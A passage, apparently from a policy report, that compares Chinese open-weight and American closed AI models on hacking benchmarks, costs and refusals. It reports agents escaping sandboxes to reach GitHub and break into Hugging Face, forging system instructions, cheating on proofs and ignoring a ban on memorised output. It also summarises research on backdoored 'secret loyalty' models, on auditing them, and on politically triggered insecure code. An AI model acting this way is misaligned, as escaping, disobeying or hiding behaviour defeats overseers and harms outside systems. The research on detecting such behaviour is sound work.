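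The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 less capable than Anthropic did. In Irregular's tests, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The attacks were based partly on real incidents. Help Net Security reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model and that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Irregular had already tested the two earlier models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that model strongest on short, self-contained tasks, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 turned partial access into complete attacks.

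Closed models did far better in Irregular's other assessments, completing 9 of 10 scenarios in one and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the model that completed 9 of 10. The sets of scenarios differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

### How far behind GLM-5.3 is

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag range from about four months to about eight. NIST puts it at around four months. Anthropic's ExploitBench result implies nearly the same lag, since Mythos Preview dates from April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Irregular first saw closed models make progress like GLM-5.3's on its scenarios with GPT-5.2 in December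 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on long attacks.

Open-weight models are closest to the frontier at building an attack from a known flaw and furthest behind at completing a long operation. UK AISI found the same split in GLM-5.2. Z.ai's training choices may partly explain the split in GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

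This makes it hard to say whether the lag is still shrinking. It appears to decline steadily from the July range of four to seven months to NIST's four months for GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's figure shows no decline since 2025, when UK AISI's range began at six months.

### Do the simulations exaggerate the danger?

TechInformed points out that the simulated networks have no defenders, so K3's one complete run is no guide to its success rate against real companies. This is a good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 will bring down a large bank, but it is less convincing for a dental practice or a small-town council, where there may be nobody watching the network. Testers also give the model a foothold, but real attackers could get one without much difficulty, because the brokers Saxe describes sell them.

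Anthropic's work on current software avoids some of these limits, but its researchers are experts. The browser attack therefore shows what GLM-5.3 adds to a skilled team and is much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

Others doubt that the models add much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find, without using such models, many of the flaws that Mythos finds, and the security company Aisle claims that its own system outperforms Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a product to sell, but it is true that skilled attackers were already dangerous before 2026. The alarm is about how many more people could do what those attackers do, for $20.40 rather than a specialist's salary.

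Tom's Hardware objects that a model of this size also needs expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 shares its base, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That is too much for a home computer, but an attacker can rent the machines, as CAISI did. Z.ai has also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which built the cheap attack in Anthropic's test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters.

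### What the American lead protects

Closed American models remain ahead in every government comparison of hacking ability so far. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. These points address the fear that the United States will lose its lead, but not the fear that hacking abilities will spread. The success of an attack on a hospital depends on the hospital's defences, and a better American model helps only if somebody uses it to improve them.

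Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview by offering the model to a chosen group, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to the public. Fasano and colleagues say that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar scores on ExploitBench. Once a flaw is found, someone must write a repair and every user must install it, which can take years for the software in old medical or industrial equipment. A four-month lead could therefore be too short to help protect a hospital scanner, even if it is plenty for a browser that updates itself overnight.

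### Open models in defenders' hands

Defenders can download the same weights, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge even while arguing that GLM-5.3 gives malicious users significantly more ability. According to SC Media, Z.ai says it used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, but flaws that old show that human reviewers had left much work undone.

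Open weights have particular advantages for this work. A bank can check confidential code with a model on its own machines. A small software company in Nairobi can use GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, whereas Project Glasswing helped the organisations that Anthropic selected.

The government tests were not designed to show whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is still an open question. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, the two hacking benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, both measure attacking ability. A high score is alarming partly because CAISI published no matching score for how well the same model finds and repairs flaws. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that GLM-5.3's release supported both sides of the argument over open weights.

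A writer for Lawfare shares the alarm but rejects the usual response to it. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies. On this view, the tests are useful mainly for helping defenders forecast what capabilities criminals will have and roughly when.

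### Two kinds of alarm

Alarm about China catching up affects relations between states differently from alarm about the spread of hacking ability. An American official who reads that China's lag has fallen to four months may want to speed up American development and tighten controls on chips. These measures might keep the United States ahead, but they would not remove the existing copies of GLM-5.3.

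The spread of these models gives both governments cause for alarm. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, and in August at least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, warned of a danger in what it had made. American models can cause the same alarm in Beijing. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but The Straits Times notes that there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, whereas agents at American companies had.

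Publishing test results carries a risk, because criminals can learn from them which open-weight model is best at hacking and download it. For GLM-5.3 the harm was probably small. Z.ai had already published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, and the press had reported the company's warning a month before CAISI released its assessment. The harm is harder to dismiss for GLM-5.2, because its developer had published no hacking scores. If a government kept such results secret, it would avoid advertising the model, but it would also fail to warn the hospitals and small companies most at risk.

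## Whether the comparisons are accurate and fair

Readers cite CAISI's figure of an eight-month lag if they find the tests reassuring and its figure of four months if they find them alarming. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. It at first estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the most capable models on average, and it estimates an average of four months for the period since January 2026.

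### The estimates side by side

| Tester and date | Measure | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, similar to GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2, similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Hacking, internal tests | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
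| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2, similar to Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | Leading open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Barry, for Epoch AI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because Chinese models are closer to the frontier in some kinds of work than in others. The testers also compare different groups. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones. This has mattered little for the hacking estimates, because the open-weight models in them were Chinese. But if an American company released a stronger open-weight model, the measured lag of open-weight models would shrink immediately, while the lag of Chinese models would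 stay the same.

The choice of tests matters more. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are nearly the same, yet its overall figure fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, which looks like rapid Chinese progress. On the seven tests of software, science and mathematics that both models took, they were never more than about two points apart, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two. GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only on the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles, where it scored 39 percent against an estimated 32 for V4 Pro.

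CAISI changed its tests between evaluating V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It left ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, out of the 15 benchmarks used for GLM-5.2's overall score. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test CAISI ran on V4 Pro, and abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of that model's score. CAISI also added ExploitBench. Part of the two-month gain may therefore come from the change in tests.

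The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by only two or three months, but leading models got much better at hacking in that time. Six months before GLM-5.3 came out in August, the newest leading model was Opus 4.6. Four months before, in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made large jumps in hacking ability. Barry's estimate places GLM-5.3 before those jumps, and CAISI's places it level with them.

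A jump in scores can also make the lag depend on how it is measured. Suppose the best American model scores 1000 in February, the next one scores 1200 in April, and a Chinese model scores 1100 in August. The Chinese model's lag is six months if measured from the last American model it beats, and four months if measured from the first one that beats it. A straight line between the two American models passes 1100 in March, so a trend line like CAISI's gives a lag of five months.

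Lags in points and in months can also change independently. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. On the day a much better closed model appears, every open-weight model falls further behind in points without falling further behind in time.

The trend is also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI's text claimed only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". There are too few estimates, and the tests change too often, to settle whether the gap is growing.

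### Public and private questions

CAISI uses both public tests, whose answers models may have memorised, and private tests, which outsiders cannot check. Several of the worst results it reports for Chinese models came from the private tests.

GLM-5.2's results show why CAISI wants private tests. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's scores put it behind the older Opus 4.6, by about 4 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and about 18 points on the private PortBench. The gap could be smaller on SWE-bench Verified because GLM-5.2 had memorised answers to it. Or GLM-5.2 may be worse at long jobs, since rewriting a whole program in another language, as PortBench requires, is a bigger job than repairing one fault, as SWE-bench Verified requires.

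More direct evidence comes from Irregular, which found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for lines that differ from the original. Memorisation would not help it find an unknown flaw in real software, because the memorised version contains the same flaw.

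The remembered code sometimes only supported a finding GLM-5.3 had already reached, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that the model would have failed four times out of five without its memory. Help Net Security reports that using memorised code broke no rules in those tests. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, on its way to correct answers. Testers therefore cannot solve the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt.

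Closed models use memorised code too. If both sides do it equally, a public test exaggerates every model's ability but may still rank the models correctly. The ranking goes wrong only if one side has memorised more, and nobody outside the companies can check this because they can't see the training data. ExploitBench is partly protected because it gives every model the repair for each flaw, so remembering the repair is no advantage, though remembering a published attack on the same flaw would be.

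Private test questions are also less secure when CAISI tests American models. CAISI reaches those models through cloud services, so a provider could in principle keep PortBench tasks and train on them, an opportunity Z.ai and DeepSeek don't have. There is no sign that any provider has done this, and contracts may forbid it, but the risk grows each time CAISI reuses the test.

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance. This protects against bias, because a tester who runs twenty benchmarks and publishes only the nine worst for China can report almost any lag. But CAISI did not say when it chose them, and a dated public list would have let outsiders confirm the claim. Choosing benchmarks in advance also does not stop a tester from favouring subjects in which one side is known to do badly, and CAISI, which had tested Chinese models since 2025, knew they were weak at hacking.

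CAISI's promise covers the overall score but not every chart. To contrast its findings with DeepSeek's, CAISI drew two panels. One shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI chose the second group based on the results, although it labelled the panel honestly and also published the full table. CAISI did not repeat the promise in its GLM-5.2 report, for which the benchmark set had changed.

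Chinese models do not always do worse on new questions. A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI hacking tools, built new web applications with planted flaws for its test, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86 percent and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The best of the five American models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86 percent.

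These differences are small. Each test network had 14 flaws, so a single flaw separates a score of 93 percent from one of 86 percent. A Security also gave the models leads to follow and tested no Anthropic models. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese models owe their scores mainly to memory.

Other testers disagree about whether the remaining error makes open-weight models look weaker or stronger than they are. UK AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treats their benchmark scores as an upper limit on their ability, arguing that such models usually do worse at whatever benchmarks leave out. Both could be right, since a model can have untapped hacking ability and still be a poor general assistant.

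### Filters on one side only

Critics can reasonably call CAISI's safeguard tests lopsided, because only the American models had filters around them. Whether that makes the tests unfair depends on what the reader wants to know.

| What the reader wants to know | Comparison that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Whether to use an American service or run a Chinese model without added filters | American service with filters, Chinese weights without |
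| Which downloaded model is safer to run | Both as downloaded weights |
| Which developer trains its models to refuse more reliably | Both with filters off |
| Which company's online service is safer | Both with filters on |
| What an attacker could do after removing the refusals | Both as altered weights, tested for ability |

CAISI's comparison matches only the top row, and few readers of a headline will notice that limit. In 2025, NIST reported 94 percent compliance with jailbreaks for R1-0528 and 8 percent for the American models. Some or all of that difference could have come from filters, if the American services had them on during the test, but many readers probably concluded that American developers train their models better.

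Separate results for OpenAI's gpt-oss would show whether open weights or DeepSeek's training explains R1-0528's higher compliance rate, because gpt-oss is American and open-weight. It is also the fairer comparison for a company that has to keep its data on its own machines, since that company can use gpt-oss or a DeepSeek model but not GPT-5. NIST's 2025 announcement gives only one combined figure, 8 percent, for gpt-oss and the three closed American models. If that figure is a plain average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, reaching 32 percent only if the other three refused everything. Even that would be about a third of R1-0528's rate, which would suggest that DeepSeek's training was weaker and that open weights alone do not explain the difference.

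In the July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, which are all closed models. But CAISI already had versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the filters disabled, for its ability tests. If it had also given those versions the malicious requests, it would have learned how much of the American advantage comes from the models' training and how much from the filters.

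Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with safeguarded Claude models has the same limit. Readers can infer little from it about how Claude would behave if somebody stole its weights and ran them without filters.

### What the models cost

CAISI's two cost comparisons favored different countries' models. In September 2025, it found that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's V3.1, on average across 13 benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with V4 Pro's cost ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The two results do not measure how far prices moved, because the models had changed on both sides and CAISI reported an average the first time and a count the second.

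The cost comparisons also depend on which American model CAISI picked. NIST's 2025 announcement does not name it, though it was probably GPT-5-mini. One cheap model is enough to show that a buyer could get better value than DeepSeek V3.1 offered, but NIST made a broader claim in its heading, that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models."

In 2026 CAISI explained how it chose an American model to compare with V4 Pro. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The match is reasonable, since GPT-5.4 mini's overall score of 749 is close to V4 Pro's 800. The rule also favours the American side because it selects V4 Pro's toughest competitor on price, and V4 Pro still won on most tests.

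The cost comparison leaves out both of CAISI's held-out tests. PortBench is missing because CAISI's method for costs cannot yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 is missing because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. The seven remaining benchmarks are all public. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. Suppose two models each cost $1 per attempt, and one solves 80 percent of its tasks while the other solves 40 percent. Counting failures, they cost $1.25 and $2.50 per solved task, but CAISI's method would put both at $1. This matters little for two models as close as V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, but it would matter for a less even pair.

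Which model is cheaper also depends on the kind of work. Per million tokens, V4 Pro cost $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for repeated input and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 respectively. In the invented tasks below, both models are assumed to use the same number of tokens.

| Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent run (200,000 new tokens, 14.8 million repeated, 100,000 written) | $0.91 | $1.71 |
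| Hard exam question (500 new, 20,000 written) | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Summary of a long document (100,000 new, 1,000 written) | $0.18 | $0.08 |

V4 Pro is the better buy for an agent that rereads its own history at every step, and GPT-5.4 mini for reading documents once. The models also differ in how much they write, which can affect the total cost more than the difference in prices does.

Prices also change quickly. In July, UK AISI estimated the cost of a long V4 Pro run at $1.19, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the prices CAISI gave in May, the run's 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them had been repeated input, the cheapest kind. DeepSeek presumably cut its prices between May and July.

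CAISI's cost and safeguard tests cover different products, so a buyer who takes both findings at face value could wrongly combine them. The costs are DeepSeek's prices for its own online service. The safeguard results are for someone who downloads the weights and runs them without added filters. That person pays for rented processors instead of tokens, and the bill depends on how busy the processors are.

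Open weights do not guarantee a low price. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the American models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, more than the cheapest American model. These figures cover only part of A Security's system, and the company calculated GLM-5.3's cost from Z.ai's official rates but used actual spending for the other models.

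### One benchmark for Kimi K3

Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. NIST says the selection of tests was small because of how K3 was hosted. K3 also attacked the simulated network, but those results did not count towards the score.

Although K3's error bar is long, it accounts only for luck on 41 tasks of one kind, not for the chance that K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. CAISI's July results for American models show how much this can matter.

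| Benchmark (percent) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57 | 41 | 38 |
| CTF-Archive | 66 | 71 | 48 |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which have nearly the same score. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 leads and is 22 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Someone who had only the ExploitBench scores would badly misjudge GPT-5.5, and could be misjudging K3 in a similar way.

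The same test can give different scores on different days. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the first July report and 24 percent in the second. That increase is well outside the first report's margin of 0.9 points, so it probably comes from a difference in how the institutes ran the test. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than this increase and likely to be real. UK AISI said it would run its usual hacking tests on K3 once Moonshot published the weights, which would put K3 on the same footing as GLM-5.2.

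### What independent replication would need

Some replication already exists. The Japanese institute's ExploitBench average for GLM-5.2, which 日本時事新聞 reported as 3.37 points out of 16, comes to 21.1 percent, almost exactly CAISI's July score. UK AISI and CAISI used different hacking tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. These two institutes share testing software and work together, so they could have made the same mistake, but the agreement between their results is the best reason to trust the four-month figure for that model.

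To repeat a whole CAISI assessment, outsiders would need the same weights at the same precision, the exact settings, and the program that connects the model to its tools. CAISI names most of these, but it runs its own version of ExploitBench with an option called AutoNudge switched on, and small changes like these can alter a score. They would also need the records of each run to check for memorised answers and cheating, and the results of all 35 models on every task to recalculate the lag.

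The private tests need a different solution. CAISI could lend PortBench to a trusted outside laboratory, or publish old tasks once it has replaced them. In May it promised an in-depth description of the test, but its July report describes PortBench in only two sentences.

The results for American models are the hardest to repeat. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but an outsider who tests GPT-5.5 on hacking gets the public version, whose filters block some of the work, and so would find a smaller American lead than CAISI did. Without the developers' help, outsiders can fully repeat only comparisons between open-weight models, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1.

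## What a released model does not reveal

A test of GLM-5.2 describes only GLM-5.2, even if every score is accurate. CAISI could measure what the model could do as Z.ai published it, and which requests it refused. The weights contain little or nothing about the other things a government worried about China's AI wants to know: how good the best Chinese system is, what the military does with it, whether a laboratory has lost control of an agent, and what Beijing intends.

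### Private models and military use

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it may already have a stronger model in training, or finished and in use by its own staff. Nothing in the download shows whether a stronger model exists or how much better it is.

The state could also have a private version of a public model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through further training alone. An intelligence service could do the same with secret data and never publish the result, leaving the public file unchanged.

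A model's weights also do not show who uses it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's 2026 report on Chinese models has an annex on "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force" (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). Running GLM-5.2 on a server in the United States could not show what connects the company to the Chinese military. Investigators have to look for contracts, advertisements and people willing to talk. In testimony to Congress on Chinese AI, Mahmood (2026) cited a Washington Post report that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence about American forces in the Iran war.

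### Training data and computing power

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that open-weight developers usually keep their training data and training programs private. A model's answers can still hint at its training. For example, a model that learned from another company's model may give that model's name when asked what it is, though it could also have picked up the name from web pages.

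Such hints are weak evidence for the distillation that US agencies alleged in September 2026. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The American companies' account records would be better evidence, but outsiders who have only the Chinese weights can't see those records.

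Computing power is half visible. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic operations needed to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many large models they are a small fraction of the total. A tester can work out their number from the published files but has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, which ChinaTalk gives as the level of the largest Chinese training runs. Training it on 167 trillion tokens would take 10^26 operations, but the published file would be the same size.

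Even a correct figure would leave out failed runs, experiments and a company's reserve chips. This is partly why Congress investigates the chip supply directly. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) announced a report on how China legally and illegally builds up its chip production and AI.

### Accidents in the laboratory

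Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, computer environments closed off from the internet and the company's other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face told the public about it before OpenAI gave its own account.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asked in October whether a Chinese laboratory would disclose such an incident. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either. Colville worries that in China the victim's report may also stay with the authorities, so the public could hear nothing from either the laboratory or the victim.

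The remaining source is the laboratories' technical papers, which vary considerably in how much they disclose. DeepSeek has disclosed the most, reporting that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other routes after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai have also reported agents that used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test. MiniMax has written about its models cheating on mathematical proofs but not about attempts to leave a sandbox. No laboratory has reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outsider's systems, and Colville found no outside tester with evidence of one.

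Moonshot wrote that K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, but did not mention any tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that let it reach a few websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Outsiders found this habit through testing, but they can't determine what earlier versions did before Moonshot retrained them, how long the staff took to notice the problem, or whether anyone else's computers were harmed.

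Developers can also withdraw information they have made public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it. The company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases.

### Intentions

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. He thinks they want to use AI across the economy. In an investigation released the same day, the House Select Committee on China said that Beijing wants control of all the technology behind AI, partly to strengthen its military. Both could be right. The companies may have different goals, since Colville reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company is pursuing superintelligence and self-improving AI.

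Benchmark scores cannot show whether a company is aiming for superintelligence, because a company with that goal and one that wants to sell a good office assistant might publish very similar models this year. Chan's reading is based on Chinese policy, so disputing it requires evidence from budgets, speeches and plans.

### Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

Hidden behaviour is in the weights, but a tester may never trigger it. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random requests has only about a 10 percent chance of triggering the misbehaviour. The chance could be much lower if somebody planted the behaviour, because that person can choose a trigger that benchmarks are unlikely to contain.

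In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. The altered models encouraged extreme acts that would help the politician, but only when the user's views already leaned that way. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of 200 conversations designed to bring it out. The rate was at most 2.5 percent in similar conversations without the right condition, and at most 1 percent in those that had the right condition but a different politician.

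Lamerton and Roger then tested five methods of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each method and model. If the questioner knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, every method failed every time. All five also failed if the questioner knew what triggered the behaviour but not whom it favoured. When the questioner knew the politician's name, the best method worked on 17 percent of attempts, and several still found nothing.

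The auditors made no detections in 30 attempts, which is a poor result, but a sample this small rules out only a detection rate above about 10 percent. Inspecting the training data worked better. Another language model could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when the share was larger. However, foreign testers of a Chinese model rarely have its training data.

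Testers have the model's weights, so they can examine its internal calculations as well as question it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second, trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary requests. Ordinary requests do not set off the hidden behaviour, so the copy does not learn it. The two models' calculations then differ most on requests close to the trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger can look for clues to it in those requests.

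The method found planted behaviours in several models. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried it on political censorship in Qwen2.5, which they had not planted. A perfect ranking of the test prompts would score 1. Theirs scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the difference between the models, and a random order scored 0.16. The test was somewhat easier than a real search because they had deliberately included a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. Many of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many.

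All this shows that someone could hide a behaviour in an open-weight model, but not whether a Chinese developer has done so. The best-known evidence on that question is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with up to 121 versions of the background instructions, and ran every combination five times. R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19 percent of cases with no added context, and in 27.2 percent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

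Each version produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between about 48 and 68 flawed programs. By a rough calculation, one or two of the 120 altered versions would look at least that bad by chance. CrowdStrike found a similar effect for mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, which is harder to explain by chance. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the flaws are an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party line.

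The American defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four newer Chinese models and one American model. Its *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. An expert named Heim told Fox News he found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had made the models do this on purpose.

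Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, found no such effect. They asked six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, for the same kinds of program in neutral terms and then for eight industries, including government and defence. None of the eight industries measurably changed how often their scanning software flagged the code. The prompts did not mention China, Tibet or the user's nationality, so the result does not contradict CrowdStrike's, but it makes it less likely that an official-sounding request is enough by itself to cause the effect.

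Booz Allen's appendix also warns that many companies run each prompt only once before they buy a model, which samples one of the many answers the model could give. A government tester who wants to detect a rise from 19 to 27 percent must first think of the condition to test, then collect hundreds of answers for each condition.

### Whether China will keep publishing

Foreign governments can test Chinese models only as long as Chinese companies publish them. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed new limits on exports with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos had added to Beijing's concern about protecting its own technology. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models become as dangerous as Mythos, China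 may also decide they are too risky to release.

Some developers have also tightened their licences. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that certain large commercial users must now negotiate separate agreements. This probably matters little to a government laboratory that runs a model only to test it.

A draft that the Ministry of Commerce published on 16 October matters more. It would require licences to export the core technology of leading AI models, including their weights. A model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

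- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk found four released Chinese models above the second limit, including Kimi K3, and none above the first. None of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai, but the third limit could cover those companies' best models. The rules would therefore be most likely to cover the models that CAISI most wants to test.

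The draft may still leave open release largely unrestricted. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and that the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But officials could grant licences automatically at first and later start refusing them.

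The controls were still a draft as of 17 November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies had already been in force for a month, and it covers licensing model weights to users abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

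Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover access through apps and online services. Foreign testers could then still query the strongest Chinese models, but without the privacy and control that a download gives them.

### How selective release distorts the lag

If China publishes only its weaker models, a comparison of published models makes it look further behind than it is. The United States also has models that the comparison misses, which has the opposite effect:

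true lag = measured lag − a + b

Here a is the number of months by which China's best private model is ahead of its best published one, and b is the number of months by which the best American model the testers have not seen is ahead of the best one they have. CAISI measured a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a Chinese laboratory then had a private model three months ahead of V4 Pro, and CAISI had seen every American model, the true lag was five months. If an American laboratory also had a private model three months ahead of the best one CAISI had seen, the true lag was eight months.

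Only the difference between a and b matters, and neither value is public. CAISI can reduce b by testing American models that the public cannot use, as it did with Mythos Preview. It has no similar way to reduce a, so its figures are more likely to overstate China's lag than to understate it.

The error would grow if Beijing capped the capability of the models companies may publish. Suppose the best American model improves by 50 points a month, the best Chinese model is always eight months behind, and from some date no Chinese company may publish a model that scores above 800.

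| Months after the cap | Best American model | Best Chinese model, private after the cap | Best new Chinese release | Measured lag | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1200 | 800 | 800 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 1350 | 950 | 800 | 11 months | 8 months |
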